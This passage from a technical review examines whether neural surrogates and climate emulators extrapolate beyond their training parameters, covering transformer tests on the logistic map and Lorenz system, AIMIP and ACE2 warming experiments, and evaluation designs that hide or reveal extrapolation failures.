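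The two measures can diverge because a doubling depends on the slope of the learned rule at the fixed point, while one-step error measures only the accuracy of the rule's output. A network's average one-step error can therefore fall while its slope at the fixed point gets worse. The true slope there is 2 − r, and the first doubling happens when it reaches −1, so a learned slope that is too steep by 0.03 shifts the doubling by about 0.03 in r, as happened in the final transformer.

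Small shifts also matter in the chaotic range, where narrow windows of stable cycles interrupt the chaos. At a growth rate of 3.9 the true map is chaotic, but the final transformer settled into a cycle of three values because its window for that cycle was wrongly shifted to include 3.9.

### Shuffled parameter labels

A network might produce period doublings because any hump-shaped rule does so when it is steep enough. To test whether the transformer had learned the effect of the growth rate, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* repeated the training with shuffled labels, so that each run was labeled with another run's growth rate. All three retrained networks no longer produced the doublings. They matched none of the true cycles, and their distance from the true distribution beyond the training range rose from 0.028 to 0.19.

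The errors inside the training range suggest that the three networks learned the average rule, 2.5x(1 − x), which is the best guess from a single state without a useful label. This rule settles at 0.6 for every growth rate. The true populations settle between 0.5 and 0.667, so a forecast of 0.6 would be wrong by 0.041 on average. The networks had errors of 0.039 to 0.042.

A second control blocked the path by which a trained transformer passes the growth rate r to the state. In one network, this raised the distance from 0.035 to 0.61 and removed the doublings. The size of the effect and the layer that mattered most varied between networks. Together, the controls show that the doublings depend on the link between each run and its parameter value. They do not show that the network recovered the equation, and the learned effect of r on the next state still differed from the true one by about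 a fifth.

### Chaos and coexisting attractors

A larger transformer of the same design was trained on runs of the Lorenz system that all ended at a fixed point. Two parameters, ρ and σ, varied, and the network again received one state at a time. On a grid of 625 parameter pairs, it correctly predicted whether the system would settle for 593 pairs. The true system kept switching between its two wings for 375 of the 625 pairs, so always predicting that it would not settle would have been right at least 60% of the time.

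The network also reproduced the switching in 362 of those 375 cases. At ρ = 28 and σ = 10, its largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.04, compared with 0.90 for the true system, so the learned motion was also chaotic. The median error in the critical ρ was 0.95, although it reached 10.7 at the lowest σ.

The researchers chose this grid and this network after seeing results over a much larger region, with ρ up to 409, so the score is more of an example than a fair average. In the larger region, the true system follows one type of cycle at 358 grid points. The chosen network found this cycle at 9 of them. A smaller network trained on more runs found it at 149, but its rollouts blew up at more than a seventh of all grid points.

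Another experiment tested whether a transformer could learn that two attractors exist at the same parameter values. In the generalised Hopf system, a state circles the origin while its distance from the origin, R, changes at the rate

dR/dt = R(μ1 + μ2 R² − R⁴)

The network saw only runs that spiralled inward. At new parameters it correctly produced either a steady state or a cycle in all 36 test rollouts, including those where the outcome depended on the starting distance. Its boundaries between regimes were slightly off. At μ2 = 1, for example, the origin became unstable at μ1 = −0.056 instead of 0.

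### Neural differential equations and bifurcations in the weights

Other kinds of network can also extrapolate across a bifurcation. Trede and colleagues used neural ODEs with restricted weights to extrapolate from steady states into Lorenz chaos and to find both ends of an oscillating regime in the Selkov system. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* also cites van Tegelen and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated bifurcation structure with neural ODEs that take the parameter as an input.

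Göbel and Cheng look for bifurcations by measuring how quickly the network weights generated by their method, JEPAWG, change as the system parameter varies. A fast change suggests the system's behaviour is changing too. For the Lorenz system with σ = 10, the weights changed fastest at ρ = 24.51, just below 24.74, where the two fixed points lose stability. For the Hénon map, a two-variable map with a period-doubling route to chaos, the method located the first five doublings.

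The method also detected a global bifurcation in the Lorenz system. This bifurcation rearranges the paths between fixed points without making any fixed point unstable, so it cannot be detected from the eigenvalues at those points. But Göbel and Cheng trained forecasters at parameter values on both sides of each bifurcation, so their method locates regime changes in the data and does not forecast unseen ones.

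### Why the two transformer studies disagree

The two studies both call their networks transformers, but they differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Collapse tests | Logistic-map tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values in training | 3, or 21 to 31 in a control | new random values in every update |
| Spread of those values | 0.0001 to 2 | 1 |
| Training runs | long, on the attractor | short, from random starting states |
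| Past states available in a rollout | up to 512 | 1 in the main test |
| Weights | about 5 million | 8,304 |
| Regime change | crisis | period doubling |

**The number of training values.** With three training values, a large network might memorise three separate behaviours without learning how the parameter connects them. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training transformers on 27 values for the food chain, 21 for the grid and 31 for the Ikeda map, over similar ranges. The transformers still kept oscillating beyond the critical value. The logistic-map transformer did not need a wide range, since it also produced doublings when trained only on growth rates from 2.9 to 3. The number of values is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failure.

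The logistic map is affine in its parameter, which makes extrapolation easier, but the systems in the collapse tests are also affine in their parameters, or very nearly so. In the Ikeda map, the parameter is added to the next state, yet the transformers never predicted the map's collapse. The demand in the grid model and the parameter of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation also enter the rate of change affinely. The food chain contains 1/K, which is almost linear in K between 0.97 and 1. The transformer trained on the quartic map also failed, even though 1 − μ|x|⁴ is affine in μ.

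A crisis is harder to predict than a local bifurcation such as the first period doubling. The period doubling depends on the slope at a fixed point, and the training runs converge on that point. A crisis depends on where the attractor meets the edge of its basin, which lies outside the attractor and therefore outside most of the training data. Prediction is still possible, since reservoirs can predict a crisis from the same data. The logistic-map tests could not examine the question because they stopped at a growth rate of 4, where the crisis occurs, and kept every prediction between 0 and 1, so no population could escape.

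Training runs that start from random states show the network how the system behaves far from its attractor. In the generalised Hopf experiment, the starting points filled a disc as wide as the largest cycle in the test region, so the training data already covered every state that the new cycles would visit. Long runs on a chaotic attractor do not cover the states the system passes through during a collapse.

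In a control experiment, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trained transformers on the Lorenz system in different ranges of ρ, with σ fixed at 10, and ran each from four starting states at ρ = 28 and 32. Training below ρ = 13.93 produced no sustained two-winged motion in any of the eight rollouts, while training from 13.93 to 24.06 produced it in all eight. In the higher range, runs can wander between the wings for a long time before they settle, so the training data may already contain motion like that of the chaotic regime. But this range is also closer to the test values, and the control can't separate the two effects. Nobody has trained the collapse transformers on runs from scattered starting states.

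**History length.** A long history can make the parameter input unnecessary. A network that receives 512 states of the food chain, which cover about ten oscillations, can infer the pattern and continue it without learning how the carrying capacity affects the system. At a new carrying capacity, the rollout starts from an oscillating history, so such a network would keep predicting oscillations, as the transformers did.

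The logistic-map transformer had less opportunity to do this. Its training runs started at random states and lasted five or six steps, so about one prediction in six had no earlier state to draw on and depended on the growth rate.

The evidence on this explanation is incomplete. When the logistic-map transformer used four past states in its rollouts, it matched the true cycles in 74% of cases, about as often as with one. With 255 past states, it matched them in only 25%. But it was trained on runs of at most 28 steps, and with 255 states it also made large errors inside the training range. These results show that the network could not handle histories much longer than those in training, but they don't show that a transformer trained on long histories would ignore the parameter.

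Zhai and colleagues offer a broader explanation, a heuristic argument that they did not test. In their account, a reservoir can lose an attractor as the real system does because its hidden state evolves in time, whereas a transformer only maps a window of past states to the next one. The logistic-map results count against the strongest version of this argument, because a fixed function from the current state to the next produced period doublings, chaos and coexisting attractors. But a transformer given only one past state works much like a fully connected network, so those results are weak evidence about attention over long histories.

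Another possibility is that the parameter signal was too small to have much effect on the collapse transformers. Zhai and colleagues describe adding the parameter to the input, with an offset in one variant, but they don't describe rescaling it. In the grid model, the parameter's training values differ by only 0.0001. The transformers were also trained with noise of 0.05 added to the data and with dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of the hidden values. The logistic-map transformer was trained without noise or dropout, on growth rates that differed by up to 1.

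A reservoir can use a very small signal because linear regression finds its output weights exactly, whereas gradient descent may neglect an input that hardly reduces the error. The grid results fit this explanation, since the only transformer run to collapse did so 360 widths of the training range above the highest training value. The Ikeda map fits it less well, because no transformer predicted the map's collapse even though its training values differ by 0.06, three times as much as those of the food chain.

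Neither study ran its transformer on the other's systems. A direct test would make three changes to the setup of the collapse transformers, one at a time: rescale the parameter, shorten the history to one state, and start the training runs from scattered states.

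## Do climate and weather emulators extrapolate to a warmer world?

Some emulators respond plausibly to a warmer world and others do not, even when they reproduce the past climate about equally well. A climate emulator is a surrogate for the atmosphere, sometimes joined to a simple ocean. Most predict the weather some hours or a day ahead and repeat this step to simulate decades. Carbon dioxide concentration and sea surface temperature are inputs that act as system parameters. Both can change during a run, but usually far more slowly than the weather. A run with a sea surface warmer than any in training is an edge test, and a run with a carbon dioxide level between two training levels is an interpolation test.

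### A sea 4 degrees warmer

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight emulators from six research groups. Each emulator was trained on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. It then simulated 1979 to 2024 from the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, without receiving the carbon dioxide level. The groups were also asked to repeat the runs with every sea temperature raised by 2 °C and by 4 °C.

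Nobody has observed such a world, so Henn and colleagues used a physics-based climate model, GFDL-CM4, to judge what is plausible. In that model, the air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and the land warms more.

| Emulator | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a sea 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | close to ERA5 | close to the physics-based model |
| DLESyM | close to ERA5 | close to the physics-based model |
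| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | close to ERA5 | general warming, with no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle, MD-1.5 | too weak | too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

The three emulators that cooled the land had also missed part of the warming in the ten years after the training period. Testing on those years was useful but not sufficient, because the two ArchesWeather emulators tracked the recent warming and still lacked the extra warming over land. The emulators' average errors over the historical period were a poorer guide to how they would behave in a warmer world. Most of them matched ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4 did, as expected, because they had trained on ERA5.

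NeuralGCM combines learned components with a physics-based solver for the large-scale flow, whose equations hold in any climate, but DLESyM did about as well without such a solver. DLESyM's inputs may have helped. It fills in sea temperatures over land by interpolating from the ocean, so warming the sea in the experiment also raised its input values over land. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 received a constant value there, which did not change when the sea warmed. Henn and colleagues doubt that this explains all the differences, and the evidence supports them, since ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM treat land in the same way but gave opposite results.

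The emulators disagree even about the warming in their training data. Shaw (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found that their estimates of warming since the start of the satellite era differ 2 to 6 times as much as those of physics-based models. Most of them also cooled the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, although changes in carbon dioxide and ozone cause much of the real cooling and the emulators received neither gas as an input. They probably predict the cooling from the rising sea temperature, and those predictions would be wrong if the sea warmed while the gases stayed the same.

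### Two causes that rise together

Giving a network the carbon dioxide level creates a different problem. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together, so historical data do not show how much each one contributes. Suppose that the land warms by 1.5 K for every kelvin of sea warming, and that in the training data the sea is always 3 K warmer for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is the sea warming and D the number of doublings, all of these rules fit the data perfectly:

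| Rule for land warming | Sea 4 K warmer, same carbon dioxide | Carbon dioxide quadrupled, sea still cool |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 S (true) | 6 K | 0 K |
| 4.5 D | 0 K | 9 K |
| −0.5 S + 6 D | −2 K | 12 K |

The wrong rules cause both errors that researchers have found in ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It responds too weakly when only the sea warms and too strongly when only carbon dioxide rises.

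Versions of ACE2 that take carbon dioxide as an input appear to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature, according to *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026). Physics-based models, by contrast, reproduce the historical warming from sea temperatures alone, even with carbon dioxide held at its pre-industrial level. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), Clark, Arcomano and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level while the sea followed its observed warming. One version of ACE2 then warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. When they made the sea 4 K warmer instead, that version predicted cooling over land.

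ACE2.1-ERA5 received no carbon dioxide input, but it still underestimated the historical warming and predicted cooler land in the 4 K test. Confusion between the two causes is therefore only part of the explanation. The network's design probably matters too, since other emulators trained under the same rules responded more realistically.

### Carbon dioxide between the training levels

An earlier emulator from the same laboratory shows how far interpolation can go. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) built *ACE2-SOM* by joining ACE2 to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water that warms and cools as it exchanges heat with the air. They trained it on settled climates simulated by SHiELD, a physics-based model, at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level. ACE2-SOM runs about 100 times faster than SHiELD.

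ACE2-SOM reproduced the equilibrium climate well at three times the 1997 CO2 level, which was not in its training data. Its error in average surface temperature was 74% lower than that of a coarser version of SHiELD that takes less compute, and its error in average precipitation was 70% lower. It also closely reproduced the increase in extreme rainfall.

The emulator did worse when carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 2% a year for 70 years, from the lowest training level to the highest. Surface temperature and precipitation followed SHiELD, but temperature and water content in the stratosphere jumped suddenly around the simulated years 2049 and 2072. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a typical stratosphere for each of the three training levels instead of how the stratosphere changes over six hours. The stratospheric values were right halfway through the run, when carbon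 dioxide passed the middle training level.

A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide exposed the same weakness more clearly. The test starts with carbon dioxide at its highest training level and the sea at the temperature that matches the lowest. Both values are in the training data, but never together, so this is a corner test. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere takes years to warm. ACE2-SOM reached the correct final climate, but far too early. Its lower atmosphere shifted to its final state within about 90 days, and its heat content rose without a matching supply of energy from the sun or the sea.

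### Training data that separate the causes

For their 2026 emulator, Clark and colleagues generated simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently. In nine five-year runs of SHiELD, the sea warmed steadily by 1 K a year while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days, ranging from a quarter of a central level to four times that level. The central level was one, two or four times the 1997 value, so concentrations could reach 16 times the 1997 value.

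The new emulator was trained on 90 simulated years, a third of them from these runs. A control emulator was trained on 90 years that included none of these runs. The new emulator's response to a sea 4 K warmer had an error of only 0.22 K, and it predicted the land warming correctly. The control did better than earlier versions of ACE2 but was clearly less accurate than the new emulator.

The sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide gave a similar result. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cools from about 222.5 K to 215 K over about 60 days. ACE2-SOM finished cooling in less than 15 days, while the new emulator matched SHiELD's pace. After ten years, the control had still not reached the right climate. Forcing the control to conserve energy slowed its response but did not correct it. The emulator trained on the random carbon dioxide data approximately conserved energy without this constraint.

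These are good results, but the extra data turned an edge test and a corner test into interpolation. The sea in the new training runs warmed by up to 5 K, so a sea 4 K warmer lies inside the training range. ACE2-SOM was likewise tested only up to its highest training level of carbon dioxide. Long runs are also not yet reliable. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the new emulator's climate shifted abruptly in year 506 and warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years.

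### Why warming is harder than cooling

Two 2018 studies showed the difficulty of extrapolating to warmer climates by putting learned components into global climate simulations. These components replaced only processes too small for the model's grid to resolve, such as clouds, while a conventional solver computed the large-scale flow.

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, trained a network on one year of simulated climate on an ocean-covered planet. In five-year runs, the network reproduced that climate closely. When they warmed the sea in steps of 1 K up to 4 K, the network could not handle the much warmer climates, and the band of tropical rain clouds became blurred. A network trained only on the climate 4 K warmer worked at the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, where temperatures fell below any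 in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year from each of these two climates, also worked at the warming levels in between.

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, found a stronger asymmetry. They trained random forests to represent rising moist air in two climates whose average surface temperatures differed by 6.5 K. The forest trained on the cooler climate had no skill within about 25° of the equator in the warmer one. The forest trained on the warmer climate predicted the cooler one well, except near the poles, where moist convection is weak.

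A warm climate contains cold places, but a cold climate has nowhere as hot as the tropics of a warm one. A simple temperature profile shows how much this matters. Suppose that the average surface temperature at latitude φ is

T = 300 − 40 sin²φ

in kelvin, so it falls from 300 at the equator to 260 at the poles. On a planet 4 K warmer, it falls from 304 to 264. Training on the cooler planet leaves out temperatures above 300, which cover 32% of the warmer planet, everywhere within 18° of the equator. Training on the warmer planet leaves out temperatures below 264, which cover only 5% of the cooler one, near the poles. Temperatures change slowly with latitude in the tropics, so a small warming makes a large area unfamiliar.

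Weather adds to the difference because temperatures vary much more from day to day at high latitudes than in the tropics, so the high-latitude training data cover a wider range. O'Gorman and Dwyer tested their explanation by training a random forest only on the parts of the warmer climate more than 25° from the equator. It failed in the tropics of the warmer climate but worked in the tropics of the cooler climate, because these resemble the warmer climate's mid-latitudes.

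### Inputs that change little with climate

If a warmer climate pushes the inputs outside their training range, one remedy is to choose inputs that stay inside it. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, replaced three inputs of a network much like that of Rasp and colleagues:

- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, its ratio to the most that the air can hold. That maximum grows almost exponentially with temperature, but relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate.
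- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an air parcel rising from near the surface. Buoyancy depends on how much warmer the parcel is than its surroundings, so it changes little when the whole column warms.
- They rescaled the heat that evaporation carries from the surface by how far the air near the surface is from saturation. What remains depends mainly on the wind.

The method resembles the use of dimensionless groups, but the new inputs can have units. Their distributions must change little as the climate warms.

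Beucler and colleagues trained networks on a simulated ocean planet 4 K cooler than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer, then did the reverse. The table gives the mean squared errors in predicted heating and moistening, in W²/m⁴. The last column shows the error of an ordinary network trained on the test climate.

| Training → test | Original inputs | Transformed inputs | Trained in the test climate |
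|---|---|---|---|
| Cold → warm | 2,167 | 422 | 362 |
| Warm → cold | 386 | 199 | 172 |

With the original inputs, the network's error was 6.0 times that of a network trained in the test climate when the test climate was warmer, and 2.2 times when it was cooler. With the transformed inputs, both ratios fell to about 1.2, so the asymmetry between warming and cooling almost disappeared. This supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs cause most of the failure.

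Adding dropout and batch normalisation, two standard remedies for overfitting, to the network with original inputs raised its cold-to-warm error from 2,167 to 3,225. On a planet with continents, the transformed inputs lowered the cold-to-warm error from 709 to 292. Rescaling evaporation works less well over land, where evaporation depends on more than air temperature.

The researchers chose the transformations by testing them on the step from the cold climate to the reference climate, so the warmest climate remained an independent test. However, these errors come from single predictions made from true states, so they do not show whether a long simulation with the network would stay accurate. The method also requires knowing which physical quantity stays the same, and few such quantities are known for a whole atmosphere.

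### Storms stronger than those in the record

A weather forecast covers only days, so a rise in carbon dioxide hardly matters during it. The nearest equivalent to extrapolation is forecasting a storm or heatwave more extreme than any in the training data. Such an event is a shift in the state, not in a system parameter, but warming makes some of these extremes more likely.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites evaluations by Sun and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026) that found serious weaknesses in AI forecasts of severe tropical cyclones and record-breaking weather. Its own tests on 178 tropical cyclones gave more favourable results. They covered GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, three recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The two models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based forecasting system by a larger margin near cyclones than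 over the whole globe.

These findings can both be true. Most cyclones resemble earlier ones, so a good average over 178 storms shows skill on severe weather in general, but it is much weaker evidence of skill on a storm stronger than any in the training record.

### No test set from the future

Researchers usually check a surrogate at a new parameter value by running the solver there and comparing the results, but no such run exists for the real climate. They can compare an emulator with a physics-based model of a warmer world, as Clark and colleagues did with SHiELD, but this measures how well the emulator copies the model. If SHiELD warms too much or too little, an accurate emulator of it will too. Simulations with randomly varied carbon dioxide are also possible only in a model, so an emulator trained on observations alone cannot benefit from them.

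Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose using the change of seasons as a substitute for climate change. A network trained on winter and tested on summer has to make predictions for warmer, moister air under the same laws of physics. To check whether performance across seasons predicts performance under climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks in each of four regions to estimate monthly rainfall. In three of the regions, networks that did better across seasons also tended to do better when trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025.

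They then trained 336 networks that represent small-scale processes, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other three seasons. They divided each error by that of a network trained on the test season, because some seasons are harder to predict. This relative error generally grew with the distance between the distributions of training and test states. For radiation at the surface, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers was the most robust to the change of season but the least accurate on the season it was fitted to. Separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies were much more accurate than the formula, and their robustness was between that of the formula and the ordinary networks.

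The seasonal test needs no extra resources and uses real variation, but it is weaker than a test of a warmer world. The rainfall check covers four decades of past change, which is much smaller than the change under 4 K of warming. Summer in one place can also resemble conditions elsewhere on the planet, so the training data of an emulator trained on the whole globe all year can already include similar conditions. The tests used single predictions, so they do not measure how errors build up in a rollout.

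*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) proposes testing ocean emulators on the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. This forcing is absent from the training data, but the ocean states stay within the range of that data. An emulator that fails there has the wrong response to forcing, whereas a failure in a warmer world could also come from unfamiliar temperatures.

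## Which evaluation designs reveal the failure, and which hide it?

A surrogate that fails at new parameter values can still get a good test score. Whether the failure shows up depends on how researchers choose the test runs, the network's settings and the error measure.

### Designs that hide the failure

The weakest design cuts each simulated run into short time windows and assigns them at random to training and testing. If 10% of the windows go to the test set, both neighbours of a test window also land there only 1% of the time, so 99% of test windows have a training neighbour one time step away. Every test window comes from a run whose parameter value the network has already seen, so the score measures how well the network fills in missing frames.

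Splitting the data by whole runs keeps frames that neighbour the test frames out of the training set, but it can leave neighbouring parameter values there. *Breakeven complexity* draws Reynolds numbers at random from three bands between 10 and 160, with 2,000 training runs and 50 test runs per band, and mixes the bands in its main experiments. A test value there typically lies within 0.02 of a training value. This suits a study of computing requirements, but a low error on such a test gives no evidence of how accurate the surrogate is at a Reynolds number of 170, which is outside the training range.

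A test value just past the edge of the training range is formally an extrapolation, but an easy one. For a surrogate that is linear in the parameter, testing past the edge by 5% of the range's width raises the largest possible one-step error by only 10%. A test's name can also obscure how far its values lie from the training range. *AutoPDEBench* (2026), which asks automated research agents to design surrogates, describes its Navier-Stokes test as generalisation to out-of-distribution parameters, although the test set contains intermediate Reynolds numbers.

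A single average over many parameter values hides where the errors are. Suppose a surrogate has an error of 0.01 at 90 test values inside the training range and 0.5 at ten values outside it. The mean error is 0.059, the geometric mean is 0.015 and the median is 0.01. *UniFluids* (2026) tests a surrogate on flows with different Mach and Reynolds numbers and reports one average over all of them. In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park and colleagues take the median over ten test runs, five from the low end of the Reynolds number range and five from the high end. If a surrogate had an error of 0.1 on all the high runs and 1.0 on all the low ones, the median would be 0.55, although no run had an error close to that.

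One-step error doesn't show how errors grow over a rollout, and a short rollout can also hide that growth. Park and colleagues scored 144 trained networks over predicted steps 10 to 20 and over the full rollout, which for most systems ran to step 100. They divided each error by the spread of the true field, so a forecast of the field's average scores 1. Over the short window, 104 networks scored below 1, but only 53 did over the full rollout. Twelve networks scored above 10 over the full rollout, while none did over the short window.

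The choice of test can also change how methods rank. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that recover equations from data. In its experiments, a ranking by prediction accuracy could reverse completely when the methods were tested on extrapolation or physical consistency.

Tuning a surrogate on the out-of-range test set makes its reported error there lower than the error a user would get. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good hyperparameter settings, whose out-of-range errors differ only by chance between training runs, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 20 errors will be about 0.21 on average, but retraining with the same setting will give an error of about 0.30 on average.

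Some tuning at the test condition is legitimate if a user could do the same. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers*, built a network that repeatedly corrects its own forecast. They chose the number of corrections for each task by checking how well forecasts for a few held-out samples satisfied the equation, which requires no solved examples. For one parameter shift, they also chose a new step size on a small held-out set. If that search used solved examples from the new setting, the result would not be strictly zero-shot.

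A single training run hides how much the test error depends on chance. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained networks from 1,000 random sets of starting weights on noisy samples of the curve A cos(Bx) + Cx + D, with x from 20 to 40, and tested them from 0 to 50. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well, but their test errors ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. Reporting only the best run would understate the average error by more than half. The experiment involved no rollout, so the spread comes from extrapolation alone.

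### Sweeping the parameter

A better test starts by running the surrogate and the solver at many parameter values, from well below the training range to well above it, and plotting the error against the parameter. The plot shows where accuracy begins to fall, as in the one-coefficient sweeps by Zhu and colleagues.

The tested parameter values must be close together near a possible bifurcation, because a surrogate that gets a critical value wrong may fail only in a narrow range. The small transformer trained on the logistic map began to oscillate at a growth rate of 2.969 instead of 3. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss this error, because the true and predicted populations both settle at a growth rate of 2.9 and both oscillate at 3.1.

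The training range should have a gap, and the test sweep should cover that gap and continue past both ends of the range. The farthest points beyond each end should be as far from the nearest training value as the centre of the gap is, so that the comparison shows the effect of having data on one side instead of both. With several parameters, the researcher also holds out a combination of values that each occur individually in training, as a corner test.

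A second curve on the same plot makes the distances easier to interpret by showing how much the true solution at each test value differs from the true solution at the nearest training value, when both start from the same state. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for four industrial design problems. It measures how easily a classifier can tell solutions in the training region from those in the test region, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 2 (perfectly). For hot metal rolling, the "easy", "medium" and "hard" shifts score 1.47, 1.77 and 1.79, so the last two are almost equally far from training. The hard shift for sheet metal forming scores only 1.12, less than the easy shift for rolling.

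### Crossing new parameters with new starting states

A surrogate may handle a new parameter value and a new kind of starting state separately but fail when both change together. A two-by-two design tests all four combinations. The errors in this example are invented:

| | Familiar kind of starting state | New kind of starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Training parameter values | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| New parameter values | 0.04 | 0.20 |

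Every cell uses starting states that are absent from training, but those in the left column come from the same random generator as the training states. The new parameter values alone add 0.02 to the error, and the new kind of starting state alone adds 0.03. The error in the last cell is 0.20, above the 0.07 expected if the two effects added up, so each change makes the other harder to handle. This could happen in a flow where the training viscosities quickly smooth away unfamiliar structures but a lower viscosity leaves them in place.

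Most studies fill only part of the table. Nguyen and Sandfeld varied the starting states at fixed parameters, which fills the top row, and most parameter tests fill the left column.

### Choosing settings and repeating the training

Researchers should choose the network's size, learning rate and other settings without using any data from outside the training range. For tests at ten times the training Reynolds number, Shi chose settings using only held-out runs at the training value. The same rule applies to the statistics used to rescale the inputs, which Park and colleagues compute from training data alone.

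However, choosing training settings by their accuracy on held-out runs from familiar systems may lead to worse extrapolation. In *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026), training on longer rollouts made autoregressive networks more accurate on familiar flows but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Validating at the edges of the training range can reduce this problem. The researcher holds out the highest and lowest training values of the system parameter, trains on the rest, and chooses the hyperparameters that forecast best at the held-out values. The researcher then trains the final network on the whole range with those hyperparameters. This favors hyperparameters that extrapolate a short way, but doesn't guarantee that they will extrapolate further.

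The researcher should then train the final design several times from different random starting weights and report every run. A failure that occurs in one run in ten will be absent from three runs 73% of the time, from ten runs 35% and from 50 runs 0.5%. Results can vary widely between runs. Shikhman trained 50 convolutional networks on option prices, and changing the payoff raised their error 12-fold on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8 across the networks.

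### Baselines and what they diagnose

An error of 0.12 at a new parameter value could be good or bad. Six baselines help to interpret it:

| Baseline | How it forecasts | What losing to it means |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | repeats the last known state | the forecast is worse than assuming that nothing changes |
| Nearest-neighbour copying | finds the most similar training state and copies what followed it | the network adds nothing to a search of its own training data |
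| Interpolation between known solutions | draws a straight line through solver runs at two training values | the network has captured the parameter's effect less well than a straight line |
| Surrogate at the nearest training parameter | gets the true starting state but the nearest training value of p | the learned response to the parameter does harm beyond the range |
| Coarse solver of equal cost | solves the true equations on a coarser grid in the same time | a user has no reason to prefer the surrogate at this value |
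| Surrogate trained at the target value | trains the same network on runs at the test value | the difference is the cost of extrapolating |

Persistence is a strong baseline when the time step is short or the flow changes slowly, but a weak one for a fast wave. A constant forecast can also be hard to beat. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve methods on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation at two unseen parameter values, one between the training values and one beyond them. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a forecast of zeros scores 0. A reservoir computer scored 32 on the interpolation test and 40 on the extrapolation test. The other eleven methods scored at most 11 on either test, and four of them did worse than a forecast of zeros on interpolation. On the Lorenz system, always predicting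 the average scored 57 on the interpolation test, while a Fourier neural operator scored 29.

Giving the surrogate the nearest training parameter instead of the correct value tests the conditioning directly. If the error is the same, either the network ignores the parameter or the system barely responds to it over that distance. The curve of differences between true solutions helps to distinguish the two. The shuffled-label control from the logistic-map study is a related test applied during training.

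The coarse solver is the baseline that researchers most often get wrong. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid-related equations and found that 60 used a weak baseline. They require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal run time against an efficient method for the equation. When they used stronger solvers to repeat the comparisons from ten articles, the solver beat the network in seven.

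A coarse solver uses the true parameter value, so its error doesn't depend on distance from the training range, although it rises when the flow develops finer structure. If the researcher plots the solver's error alongside the surrogate's across the parameter sweep, the surrogate's may be lower inside the training range and higher further out. The point where the two curves cross is a practical limit on the surrogate's use.

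A surrogate trained at the target parameter value shows how low the network's error could be with the right data. If its error is also high, the system is hard to forecast at that value and extrapolation is not the main problem. Beucler and colleagues made this comparison for their climate networks. Shi did not, so the U-Net's 35% error at a Reynolds number of 10,000 could partly reflect how hard that flow is for any U-Net of that size.

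Two of these baselines can be combined into a skill score, which weather forecasters use to place a forecast between a simple reference and an ideal:

skill = (E_near − E) / (E_near − E_target)

Here E is the surrogate's error, E_near is its error when run at the nearest training parameter, and E_target is the error of a surrogate trained at the target value. If E = 0.12, E_near = 0.30 and E_target = 0.06, the skill is 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75, so conditioning has closed three quarters of the gap between E_near and E_target. A score of 0 means that the correct parameter value did not improve the forecast, and a negative score means that it made the forecast worse. If E_near and E_target are almost equal, the score is meaningless because the test value is too close to the training data.

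### Measures for short and long forecasts

The natural measure for short forecasts is the rollout error at each step, or the time until it passes a threshold. In a chaotic system, researchers should scale time by the Lyapunov exponent, which can change with the parameter. If the exponent is 0.1 at a training value and 0.2 at a test value, then over 20 time units the true system multiplies a small error by about 7 at the training value and about 55 at the test value. Comparing errors at a fixed time would then make the test value look harder, even for a surrogate that had learned the dynamics equally well at both.

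Long forecasts need measures of long-run behaviour, and each can miss something different:

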